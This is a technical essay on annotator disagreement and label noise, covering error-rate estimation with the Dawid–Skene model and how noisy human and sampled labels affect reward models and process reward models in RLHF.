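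The second pass improved agreement between people slightly. Character F1 was 0.31 to 0.35 between first-pass marks and 0.36 to 0.39 between revised marks. The researchers compared only sets of marks that had no translator in common, so the gain doesn't come from reviewers copying the people they were compared with. If most disagreement came from slips that a second look can catch, agreement should have risen much more. Most of the disagreement on translation errors therefore comes from differing standards, choices about where a span begins and ends, or errors that people overlook twice.

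Other repeated-labelling studies find changes that don't look like random slips. Shvets found that the expert who relabelled the Sumerian myths assigned much the same sequence of functions both times but started them one segment apart. A segment-by-segment comparison counts each shift as a disagreement, although the expert changed only where one function ends and the next begins.

Disagreement also depends on how researchers pose the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of model responses. The students rated each response from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose the better of each pair. A student's ratings implied the same preference as that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, which is about how often two different students' direct choices agreed (59%). Most pairs that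 caused severe disagreement in one format did not do so in the other. The students were judging whole responses with deliberately vague instructions, so factual labels may well be more stable. Still, the result suggests that a single disagreement between two people is not enough reason to call an item ambiguous.

Some projects have an adjudicator settle the differences between reviewers. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of software agents that operate a computer, two reviewers labelled the same 32 records of the agents' work and differed on 110 fields. The adjudicator changed the first reviewer's label in 17 of those fields (15%). Many of the disagreements were over whether an event was "not observed" or "unknown", which clearer guidelines might have prevented. The adjudicator looked only at fields where the reviewers differed, so any mistake they both made stayed in the data.

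### Asking annotators for their reasons

*VariErr NLI* goes further by adding a second round in which annotators reviewed the reasons for their labels. Four annotators wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels on 500 pairs of sentences. At least a month later, they judged these explanations without seeing who had written them, and accepted 89% of their own. A majority of the other three annotators accepted the explanation in 83% of cases.

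The researchers counted 129 of the 878 different labels (15%) as errors because nobody who had chosen the label still accepted their own explanation for it. Removing these labels lowered the average number per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so roughly two thirds of the extra labels remained. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, and to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the labels that peers accepted. Some of that rise is automatic, since deleting labels that most colleagues reject leaves a more uniform set.

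Whether a label counts as an error also depends on who judges it. In one item, annotators read that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each and had to decide whether it follows that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradicts" but later rejected the explanation for that label, which made it an error under the researchers' rule. Two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation, so the label would be valid if decided by a majority vote among those three.

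*From Ground Truth to Measurement* applies a statistical model to these data and shows how much the definition of error affects the result. The model splits the chance of a wrong label into how hard the item is, how error-prone the annotator is in general, and how the particular occasion went. When the researchers defined an error as a departure from the consensus, differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variation assigned to these three sources, and differences between annotators for 13%. When they defined it as a label that its annotator later rejected, differences between items accounted for almost none of the variation, and differences between annotators became by far the largest source. With only four annotators, the size of the annotator effect is very uncertain. The reversal makes sense, though, because an ambiguous item leads people away from the consensus, but they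 can still stand by their labels.

*VariErr NLI* used items known to divide annotators, so the share of legitimate variation should be much lower for sentences about dates and doses. The method is also slow, with each annotator spending about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. *EVADE* (2025) tests whether language models can write and judge the explanations instead. Annotators can only reject labels that somebody gave, so an error that nobody flagged in the first round would never come up for review.

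### When disagreement is worth keeping

Some researchers argue that projects shouldn't always try to remove disagreement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television. The rules produced high agreement, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted. When a label is supposed to record how people see something, forcing annotators to agree can destroy the information the researchers wanted.

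Kraus and Kroll sort labelling tasks by how much the answer depends on the annotator. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is noise. Recognising what is in a picture usually has one too, though some cases are ambiguous. Identifying sexist language draws on people's own beliefs and experience, so researchers should record the whole range of answers. Labels for relevance, tone or excessive praise belong towards this end of the scale.

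Disagreement over factual labels is mostly error. A sentence saying that Michael Collins walked on the Moon is false even if two of three annotators believe it, so a label of "33% false" measures the annotators' beliefs rather than the sentence's accuracy. The split can still be a useful sign that somebody should check the claim. Annotators also have real differences over rounding, common knowledge and weak sources, but guidelines can settle most of these. Where they don't, a note that the rule is unclear is more useful than a percentage.

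Disagreement can also come from the working conditions. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) reports that researchers in an earlier project agreed on the better of two summaries 65% to 80% of the time, depending on difficulty, and 95% of the time when they discussed their choices. Discussion may have exposed oversights, or the less confident person may have given way. In their own experiment, Gooding and colleagues gave six trained annotators a new interface and asked them to rank several summaries instead of picking one. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46, then recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items as the annotators got used to the interface. Some of the extra disagreement therefore came from unfamiliarity with the software rather than legitimate differences of opinion.

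### From agreement to an error rate

For questions with one right answer, a simple formula turns agreement into an estimate of the error rate. Assume that both annotators mislabel a share e of the sentences, that e is the same for good and bad sentences, and that one annotator's mistakes are independent of the other's. On a yes/no label, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

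Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

The agreement of 83% on irrelevance that Wu and colleagues reported corresponds to an error rate of about 9%, and their 92% on factual errors to about 4%. (The equation has a second solution, 91% and 96%, which would mean that annotators are nearly always wrong.)

These estimates are close to the lowest possible values. Each disagreement contains one wrong label, so the average error rate can never be below half the disagreement, which is 8.5% for irrelevance and 4% for facts. Independent annotators rarely make the same mistake, so the formula adds very little to that minimum. In practice, shared mistakes can add much more. A general identity, which *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) uses for automatic classifiers, shows how:

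agreement = 1 − (A's error rate) − (B's error rate) + 2 × (share of sentences both get wrong)

Suppose 5 of the 86 sentences that A and B both passed contain errors like the one about Collins, and that A is wrong on four of the eight disputed sentences and B on the other four. Each annotator then has 9 wrong labels, and the identity gives agreement of 1 − 0.09 − 0.09 + 0.10 = 92%. Agreement is unchanged, although each annotator's error rate has risen from 4% to 9%. For factual labels, the safest reading of "about 4%" is therefore "at least 4%". For irrelevance labels, even that minimum is doubtful, since neither annotator may be wrong in some of the disagreements.

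### Three readings of the same table

A single error rate also hides the difference between misses and false flags. Allow annotators a miss rate m on bad sentences and a separate false-flag rate f on good ones, and keep the assumption that A and B have the same rates and make independent mistakes. The running example then fits every combination of m and f that satisfies

(0.10 − f) × (0.90 − m) = 0.05

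Here each annotator flags 0.10 of the sentences and passes 0.90. Both flag 0.06, which is 0.05 more than the 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 expected by chance. The share of bad sentences is then (0.10 − f) / (1 − m − f). The table gives three readings, plus one in which m and f are equal.

| Miss rate | False-flag rate | Bad sentences | Wrong labels per annotator, out of 100 | Share of one annotator's flags that are wrong |
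|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 16.7% | 6.7 | 0% |
| about 20% | about 3% | about 10% | about 4.5 | about 25% |
| 4.2% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 4.2 | 39% |
| 0% | 4.4% | 5.8% | 4.2 | 42% |

In the first row, every flag is right, but A and B each miss two fifths of the bad sentences. They would both miss 16% of them, so two or three bad sentences are among the 86 that neither flagged. In the last row, they flag every bad sentence, but more than two fifths of their flags are false. A developer would need to fix opposite problems in the two cases, even though the labels are identical. Labelling 10,000 sentences would not show which case applies if the proportions stayed the same.

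The single-rate formula gives 4.2% for all four rows, although the first row has 6.7 wrong labels in 100. The formula assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent across all sentences. If annotators often miss errors but rarely flag good sentences, their mistakes are concentrated on the bad sentences, and they will be wrong together more often than their overall error rates suggest, even if their mistakes are independent among the bad sentences and among the good ones. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises an earlier paper for confusing these two kinds of independence and so getting the error rates wrong.

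Even with a low error rate, a large share of the flags can be wrong. In the third row, A and B label 96% of good sentences and 96% of bad ones correctly, but 39% of their flags are false because there are about fifteen times as many good sentences as bad ones.

### The Dawid–Skene model

A third annotator, C, can help choose between the readings. If A and B miss 40% of errors and never raise false flags, all eight sentences they disagree on are bad, and C, with the same rates, should flag about five of them. If A and B miss no errors, all eight are good, and C will probably flag none.

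The standard way to use this information comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who were working on errors in patient records. They treat the correct label as unknown and give each annotator separate error rates. For yes/no labels, that means a miss rate and a false-flag rate for each person, plus the overall share of bad sentences. If these numbers are known, the probability that a sentence is bad follows from two products:

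bad score = share of bad sentences × (1 − m) for each annotator who flagged it × m for each who passed it

good score = share of good sentences × f for each annotator who flagged it × (1 − f) for each who passed it

probability bad = bad score / (bad score + good score)

Two of three annotators can flag an item that is probably good. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example, with its two categories read here as "bad" and "good". In it, 20% of the items are bad. The first annotator misses 25% of the bad items and wrongly flags 40% of the good ones. These rates are 35% and 30% for the second annotator, and 10% and 20% for the third, who is more careful. If the first two flag an item and the third passes it, multiplying each category's share of the items by the probabilities of those three decisions gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for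 bad and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for good. The probability that the item is bad is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%.

In a real project nobody knows the rates in advance. Dawid and Skene estimate them with the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, which works in rounds:

1. Guess how likely each sentence is to be bad, for example from the share of annotators who flagged it.
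2. Use these probabilities as fractional counts to estimate the rates. The share of bad sentences is their average. A's miss rate is the sum of the probabilities for the sentences A passed, divided by the sum for all sentences. A's false-flag rate is the same kind of fraction, calculated from the probabilities that sentences are good.
3. Recalculate each sentence's probability from the new rates.
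4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose C also flags 10 of the 100 sentences and shares 6 flags with each of the other two annotators, with 5 sentences flagged by all three. The table shows how the probabilities change.

| Annotators who flag the sentence | Sentences | First guess | After one round | Final probability that it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
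| Two | 3 | 67% | 95% | 90% |
| One | 9 | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| None | 83 | 0% | 0.2% | less than 0.1% |

The first round gives a miss rate of 27% and a false-flag rate of 3%. The final estimates are a miss rate of 15% and a false-flag rate of 3.3%, with 8.2% of sentences bad. These final estimates are one point on the curve of values consistent with A and B's labels alone.

With so few flags, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the counts. If all three annotators had shared four flags instead of five, with each pair still sharing six, the estimated miss rate would be 33%. The algorithm can also stop at a local optimum, as *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) notes, so analysts commonly run it from several starting points.

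The method generally needs three annotators because two give fewer independent numbers than there are unknowns. With two annotators there are five unknowns, which are each person's miss rate and false-flag rate and the share of bad sentences. Their labels form a table of four cells, which supplies only three independent numbers because the cells must add up to 100%. With three annotators there are seven unknowns and eight possible patterns of labels, which supply seven independent numbers, just enough. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) gives the number of unknowns as (J × K + 1) × (K − 1) for J annotators and K labels. It also points out that the labels are mathematically interchangeable. The model would fit equally well if "flag" meant "good" and everyone were usually wrong, so the analyst has to assume that annotators do better than chance.

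Some methods work with only two annotators, but each needs additional information. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* describes a method from veterinary medicine that applies two tests to two populations with different rates of disease. This gives six independent numbers for six unknowns, provided that the tests are equally accurate in both populations. Similarly, A and B could label answers from a weak model and a strong one. But if the strong model's mistakes are subtler, A and B will miss more of them, and the method will fail because their accuracy differs between the two sets.

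Known answers can also help estimate how much of the disagreement is error. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid–Skene model with only two annotators, both of them language models. It set the starting values from 400 human labels and assumed that both annotators were usually right. Labels from two annotators provide little information on their own, so the results depend heavily on the starting values and that assumption.

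### Mistakes that everyone makes

The Dawid–Skene model gives each annotator separate error rates, so it allows for strict and lenient annotators. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the model also assumes that annotators behave the same way throughout and that their labels depend only on whether the sentence is good or bad. Tired annotators violate the first assumption. The second is harder to defend because some errors are easier to see than others.

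Suppose 10 of 100 sentences contain an error. All three annotators flag the five obvious errors and pass the other five, which resemble the claim about Collins. Because the annotators agree on every sentence, the model estimates that they make no mistakes and that 5% of the sentences are bad, but they have missed half of the errors and the true figure is 10%. Adding ten more annotators with the same gap in their knowledge would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. Shared false flags have the opposite effect, because the model counts a true statement as an error if every annotator wrongly believes it is a myth.

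In a project on marking names in text, Passonneau and Carpenter saw several annotators miss the same hard-to-recognise names. Diagnostic tests in medicine have the same problem. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tests may fail together because they measure the same substance in the blood, or because they are all poor at detecting mild cases. Annotators who consult the same encyclopedia or misread the guidelines in the same way can likewise make the same errors.

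Three annotators also leave no spare information for checking the assumption, because estimating the seven unknowns uses all seven independent numbers. A fourth annotator would give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, enough to reveal some kinds of dependence but not errors that all four miss. Researchers have also extended the model to let some items be harder than others, but *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether labels alone can determine the unknowns in these more complex versions.

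A simple model that assumes annotators make errors independently may be better than trusting one annotator, even when that assumption is wrong. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the estimated error rates, but treating one imperfect test as the truth was much worse. For factual sentences, the most direct way to find errors that every annotator missed is to check a random sample of the sentences they all passed against better sources than they had.

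## What wrong labels do to the reward model

Most of the labels used to train a reward model come from a single annotator. Wu and colleagues collected labels on about 3,350 answers but had two workers label only 300 of them, so for more than nine in ten answers there was no second label to reveal a mistake. Some mistakes do little damage because training averages over thousands of segments, but others change what the reward model learns, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help.

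### From marked spans to a training loss

The workers highlighted spans of any length, but the reward models classify fixed segments. The researchers therefore needed rules to convert spans into segment labels, and these rules remove some noise but also add some.

A segment counts as bad if any marked span overlaps it. This rule removes most disagreements over boundaries, since "five" and "five days later" both flag the same Apollo sentence. But it can also turn a small highlighting mistake into a wrong label. The relevance model works on sub-sentences, so a highlight that runs one word past a comma also flags the next sub-sentence. The factual model works on whole sentences, so the flag for "five" also covers the correct landing date. That label is correct, because the sentence does contain an error, but the model has to learn from other examples which words are wrong.

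The filter described earlier deletes relevance marks under five words. A sub-sentence that loses its only mark this way goes into the training data as "no error", even if the mark was correct. The guidelines made this more likely by telling workers to mark each span "as short as possible", so a worker who highlighted three irrelevant words could lose a correct mark by following the instructions. Factual errors have no such filter, so a single wrong digit still counts.

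Wu and colleagues left sentences with only a relevance error out of the factual model's training, because nobody had checked their facts and labeling them "no error" would have created missed errors. They kept sentences with both kinds of error. Suppose 40 of 100 sentences contain something irrelevant and 20 contain a factual error, including 8 of those 40. Dropping the 32 sentences with only a relevance error raises the share with a factual error from 20% to 29% (20 of 68). All 8 remaining sentences with irrelevant material also have a factual error, so the model could learn to treat irrelevance as a sign of factual error. The published counts don't show how often this happened.

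Each remaining segment adds one term to the training loss, the number that training tries to make small. The model reads the whole answer, with a separator before each segment, and at each separator it gives a probability p that the segment contains an error. The factual model also reads the source passages. The usual loss for such a yes/no label is

loss = −log(p) if the segment has a flag, and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't

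A flagged sentence adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a 90% chance of being bad, and 2.30 if the model gave it 10%. A false flag on a sentence the model scored correctly therefore adds about twenty times as much as a true flag on a sentence it already scored as bad. All segments have the same weight, whatever their length. Wu and colleagues went through the training data 50 times, often enough for a model to start memorising individual wrong labels. They limited this by keeping the version that scored best on separate answers, but the same workers had labelled those answers too.

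The completeness model is trained on pairs of answers instead of flags, and software made the pairs. Workers had rewritten each faulty answer, and the software matched every part of the rewritten version to the most similar sentence in the source passages. It did the same for four new answers from the model, then ranked the four by how well their passage sentences matched those of the rewritten version. The researchers checked 50 of the matches by hand and found that over 90% were correct, so even perfect human corrections would have produced some wrong pairs.

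### The scores that noisy labels teach

Let q be the true chance that a sentence is bad, given everything the reward model can see. Annotators flag a bad sentence with probability 1 − m and a good one with probability f, where m is the miss rate and f the false-flag rate. The chance that the sentence carries a flag is therefore

t = (1 − m)q + f(1 − q)

If annotators flag a fraction t of such sentences and the model gives each one a probability p of being flagged, the average loss is −t log(p) − (1 − t) log(1 − p). Its slope is zero when t/p = (1 − t)/(1 − p), which gives p = t. With enough data, the model therefore learns how often annotators flag such sentences, which differs from how often the sentences are bad.

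If both error rates equal e, the formula becomes t = e + (1 − 2e)q. With e = 10%, a sentence that is certainly good scores 10%, one that is certainly bad scores 90%, and one with an even chance still scores 50%. As long as e is below one half, the errors move scores closer to 50% but not across it.

Unequal rates move the decision point. The model scores a sentence above 50% only if

q > (0.5 − f) / (1 − m − f)

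With m = 20% and f = 3%, this is 0.47/0.77, or 61%, so a sentence with a 55% chance of being wrong would pass. The table shows the formula's results for the four readings of A and B's labels from the previous section.

| Miss rate | False-flag rate | Score of a certainly good sentence | Score of a certainly bad sentence | Model flags when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 83% |
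| 20% | 3% | 3% | 80% | 61% |
| 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 95.8% | 50% |
| 0% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 100% | 48% |

If annotators miss half of all errors and never flag a correct sentence, a model that has learned their labels perfectly will give even a certainly bad sentence a score of only 50%. If the model flags only sentences that score above 50%, it will flag nothing.

However, a sentence with a higher q still gets a higher score as long as m + f is below 100%. In the second row, a developer who knew both rates could lower the cut-off from 50% to 41.5% and recover the right decisions. This only works if annotators make mistakes at the same rates on every kind of sentence.

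### Noise in the training updates

Wrong labels also slow learning. Training changes a model in many small updates, and the gradient for a sentence is the direction and size of the update based on its label. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, worked out how label noise affects the average squared size of these gradients.

They assume a simple model in which the gradient is the prediction minus the label, multiplied by a vector v that represents the sentence. Take a model that already predicts the true chance q. A bad sentence, with label 1, turns up with probability q and gives a squared difference of (1 − q)². A good one, with label 0, turns up with probability 1 − q and gives q². With correct labels, the average is

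[q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q²] × |v|² = q(1 − q) × |v|²

Now reverse a share e of the labels at random. The average for reversed labels is q³ + (1 − q)³, which equals 1 − 3q(1 − q), so the overall average becomes

[(1 − e)q(1 − q) + e(1 − 3q(1 − q))] × |v|² = [(1 − 4e)q(1 − q) + e] × |v|²

Li and colleagues treat q(1 − q) as the useful part because it is largest where even an ideal model would be unsure. Noise multiplies this part by 1 − 4e and adds a constant e for every sentence, however obvious its label. Suppose 90% of sentences are almost certainly good (q = 1%), 10% are toss-ups (q = 50%), and all have vectors of equal length. The toss-ups supply 74% of the total with correct labels but only 32% when 5% of labels are reversed, because mistakes on easy sentences then account for most of the total.

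A model can still learn from labels with e = 25%, even though the useful part of the squared gradient vanishes there, because good sentences would score 25% and bad ones 75%. The squared gradient measures how much the updates scatter, and calling part of it useful is an interpretation. The number of labels needed to estimate q with a given precision is easier to interpret. With 5% of labels reversed, it rises by about 23% for a sentence with q = 50% and roughly sevenfold for one with q = 1%.

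Experiments by Li and colleagues partly support the view that noise matters more than the amount of data. They used 565,000 solutions to image-based problems, divided into 3.17 million machine-labelled steps. A step was labelled correct if at least one of 16 machine-written continuations reached the right answer, and the label was considered more reliable when more continuations did. Training on all the data gave an F1 score of 65.1 on a human-labelled test, and training on a random quarter gave 63.4. Training on a quarter chosen for reliable labels and a mix of good and bad steps gave 65.5.

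Reliable labels alone did not help, though. The quarter of the data with the most reliable "correct" labels scored 62.8, below the random quarter, while a quarter with many doubtful "correct" labels scored 64.2. That quarter had error labels on 12.6% of its steps, against 3.6% in the random quarter. When errors are rare, a model may gain more from training on enough bad steps than from cleaner labels, although the scores here differ by only one or two points.

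### Experiments that reverse labels on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of noise directly by reversing a known share of labels before training. They have done this for preferences between whole answers, but apparently not for segment labels.

Reward models trained on preferences look robust to wrong labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), performance hardly changed until the researchers had reversed 30% to 40% of the labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that average accuracy on a public test fell from 84% to 76% when half of the training labels were arbitrary. Some arbitrary labels are correct by chance, so fewer than half of the labels were wrong.

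Accuracy doesn't show all the damage that wrong labels do. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a different Wu (2026) reversed 10% of the preferences. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but the model changed its choice on 11% of pairs. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers also shrank. It halved when 16% of labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were reversed for one with 2 billion.

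The formula for equal error rates explains most of this. Reversing preferences at random makes both error rates equal, which compresses the scores and leaves the 50% point in place. The fit isn't exact. The formula implies that the gap should halve by the time 25% of preferences are reversed, at the latest, but the larger model's gap had not yet halved at that rate.

Segment labels don't have this symmetry, because misses and false flags need not be equally common. The translators who revised their own marks had missed real errors far more often than they had flagged false ones. So the finding that a third of preferences can be wrong without much loss of accuracy doesn't show how many missed errors a sentence-level model can tolerate.

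### Noise that follows a pattern

Independent mistakes partly cancel out over a large dataset, but mistakes within one answer often share a cause, such as the false belief about Michael Collins, so the model is trained on the same error several times. The formula given earlier for agreement figures applies here too. With ten sentences per answer and a correlation of 0.2 between mistakes in the same answer, 1,000 sentences are worth about as much as 360 with independent mistakes. If mistakes are equally common in every kind of sentence, the correlation slows learning but doesn't change what the model would learn from unlimited data.

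Label errors that depend on a sentence's style can change how the reward model ranks sentences. Suppose annotators miss 40% of the errors in confident sentences and 10% of those in hesitant ones, and wrongly flag 3% of correct sentences in both styles. A model trained to predict their flags would give a confident sentence that is 80% likely to be wrong a 0.03 + 0.57 × 0.8 = 49% chance of being flagged. It would give a hesitant sentence that is 60% likely to be wrong a 0.03 + 0.87 × 0.6 = 55% chance. With a cut-off of 50%, the model would flag only the hesitant sentence, although the confident one is more likely to be wrong. No single cut-off corrects this, because the two sentences are ranked in the wrong order. With more labels from the same annotators, the model would only learn this preference for confident sentences more precisely.

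Wu's experiments with preferences show that it matters which labels are wrong. When he reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs that were closest, the model's choice changed on 40% of pairs, nearly as many as when he reversed half of all labels at random (44%). Reversing the 30% with the clearest difference changed its choice on only 23%. Human errors are probably concentrated on close calls too, but annotators label many of those correctly, so reversing all of them exaggerates the problem.

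Label noise also increases the influence of superficial features on the reward model's scores. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed. At that point the labels contain no information about which answer is better, so the model's preference for length must come from something other than the labels.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports a similar interaction for agents that act on observations instead of writing text. Label noise combined with distracting features caused a large loss in performance, and adding more noisy preferences seemed to make the results worse. On the kind of data used for training, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels, but it failed in the new situations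 that came up during reinforcement learning. A test on familiar data would therefore not have revealed the problem.

### Reward-model accuracy beside human agreement

The table compares Wu and colleagues' reward models with the agreement between two of their workers. The kappas for the first two models are estimates from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

| Question | Reward model: accuracy | Reward model: kappa | Two workers: agreement | Two workers: kappa |
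|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, per sub-sentence | 69.6% | 0.39 | 83% | 0.66 |
| Factual error, per sentence | 77.8% | 0.50 | 92% | 0.57 to 0.82 |
| Completeness | 70.9% (pairs) | 0.42 | 85% (yes/no per answer) | 0.60 |
| Overall preference, pairs | 57.2% | 0.14 | Not reported | Not reported |

The factual model has the highest accuracy, but a model that always answered "no error" would be right on about two thirds of the sentences. The two accuracy figures for completeness measure different tasks. The workers judged whether one answer left anything out, while the model picked the more complete of two answers, probably from pairs that the matching software had made.

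A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which humans agree with each other, although people often treat that rate as the limit. Suppose each worker mislabels 9% of the sub-sentences at random, the rate that matches 83% agreement. A model that always gave the correct label would match a worker's label 91% of the time, because only the worker could be wrong. For factual errors, it would match 96% of the time, while humans agree with each other 92% of the time. A model trained on many people's labels can be more accurate than any one of them, because it averages out their individual mistakes.

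A reward model can also score well by copying the workers' shared mistakes. If every worker misses the same kind of error, a model that also misses it will match their labels. Accuracy above human agreement would therefore not prove that the model was right more often than people.

Wu and colleagues' models were well below either limit, and wrong labels are not the only likely reason. The researchers looked at 20 sub-sentences on which the relevance model disagreed with the workers. All 20 contained background information closely related to the question, which the workers had sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected. Under the guidelines, such information was relevant if a human-written reference answer used it. The workers could see that reference answer, but the model was given only the question and the answer it was scoring. For much background information, q therefore stayed well away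 from 0 and 1, however careful the workers were.

Most of the factual model's mistakes came instead from sentences that rephrased the passages freely rather than copying them. More than 80% of the factual errors that workers marked were in sentences that answered the question directly, and the model caught over 80% of those errors.

### Human and machine labels for reasoning steps

Step labels are expensive to collect by hand, so developers often estimate them by Monte Carlo sampling. A language model receives a problem and a partial solution, then finishes the solution several times. Developers usually count the last step of the partial solution as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right final answer.

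This label measures whether the model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is right. A capable model may correct an earlier error, so a bad step passes, while a weaker model may fail after a good step, so that step is falsely flagged. If each continuation succeeds with probability r, the chance that a step passes is 1 − (1 − r)^N for N continuations. With r = 10%, this is 57% for eight continuations and 81% for sixteen. The formula is the same for good and bad steps, so adding continuations reduces false flags but lets more bad steps pass.

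*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu et al., 2026) compared sampled labels with the human labels in PRM800K. They agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. Agreement was slightly lower with a general model of 32 billion parameters than with a mathematical model of 1.5 billion. Some of the disagreements may be human errors, but people are unlikely to have mislabelled a third of the steps.

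The mistakes also follow a pattern. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared sampled labels with human ones on 3,400 solutions from ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step. On questions the sampling model seldom solved, its labels tended to place the first error too early. Labels from a stronger model more often placed it too late, mainly on questions that model usually solved. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to score correct steps too low in hard problems and wrong steps too high in easy ones.

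*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares models of the same kind trained on labels from different sources, using two tests. In the best-of-8 test, the reward model picks one of eight solutions and gets credit if that solution's final answer is right. The ProcessBench score (F1) combines the percentage of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first error with the percentage of flawless solutions in which it finds no error.

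| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations, public dataset | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Sampled continuations, own dataset | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, same 860,000 | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels gave by far the best error detection despite covering the fewest solutions, but sampled labels gave the highest best-of-8 score. The differences in that test are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers was right more often (66.2%) than using any of the four models to choose. Best-of-8 also counts a solution as right when faulty reasoning ends in a correct answer. On ProcessBench solutions of this type, the model trained on human labels found the error in 38% of cases, compared with 4% for the one trained on the public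 sampled labels.

The human and machine labels cover different solutions, so part of the human labels' advantage may come from the solutions themselves. The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which use the same 860,000 solutions. Replacing the sampled labels with a language model's labels raised F1 from 40.1 to 46.5. Training only on the solutions where both methods put the error in the same place, about 40% of the data, worked about as well as training on the full set with the language model's labels.

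Both Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that the reward model got worse when a step counted as correct only if several continuations succeeded, though one might expect this stricter rule to reduce the noise. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule labels hard but correct steps as errors. Only 3.6% of the steps in their data had an error label, so wrongly flagging even 1 in 25 of the others would add more error labels than there were originally.

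Xie and colleagues tried to repair sampled labels in two stages. First, they used a language model to find continuations that reached the right answer only by correcting the step being labelled, and stopped counting those as successes. Then they trained a reward model and compared its scores with the labels. Where the two differed by more than a set amount, they replaced the label with the score and trained again, for three rounds. F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 to 44.3 after the first stage and to 57.4 after the second.

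For the models Xie and colleagues used, the first stage raised the labels' agreement with human labels only from 66.5% to 69.3%, but F1 rose by 14 points. This contrast suggests that the type of mistake matters more than the number, although the label check used different solutions from the training data. The second stage is riskier because a reward model that has learned a systematic mistake could overwrite correct labels. Xie and colleagues justify this stage by saying that little noise remains after the first, so a label is probably wrong if the reward model strongly disagrees with it. That is doubtful when the labels match human ones only 69% of the time.

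Without using an outside judge, Ding and colleagues divide the success rate after each step by the sampling model's usual success rate on that question, so that a hard question doesn't make every step look bad. Near the first apparent error, they use this ratio as the label instead of a plain yes or no, because sampled labels often miss the true position by a step or two. The reward model soon began to fit the noise when they left these changes out. With 197,000 solutions and both changes, it reached an F1 of 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 for human labels. The paper's headline gain is from 19.9 to 59.1, but the lower figure belongs to an ordinary language model that was only instructed to find errors, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the cleaning.

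The SCAN model and the model trained on human labels also make different kinds of mistakes, which the average doesn't show. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, the SCAN model found the first error in 44% and 38% of flawed solutions, compared with 36% and 30% for the model trained on human labels. But it passed only 48% and 53% of the solutions without errors, while the other model passed 87% and 86%.

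## How reward errors on single sentences reach the trained model

Reinforcement learning turns the reward models' scores into small changes in the probability of each token. A wrong score for one sentence can also affect words outside that sentence. If a reward model keeps making the same mistake, the policy may learn to write longer answers or to prefer a particular kind of false statement.

### The reward for each token

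Wu and colleagues combine their three reward models in one formula:

reward for token t = sum of (weight × segment reward) for all segments that end at t − β × log(policy's probability of token t / starting model's probability of token t)

Each segment's reward goes to its last token, and the completeness reward goes to the last token of the answer. The weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness. A penalty for drifting from the starting model also reduces the reward. With β = 0.3, the penalty for a token that has become twice as likely as it was at the start is 0.3 × log 2 = 0.21.

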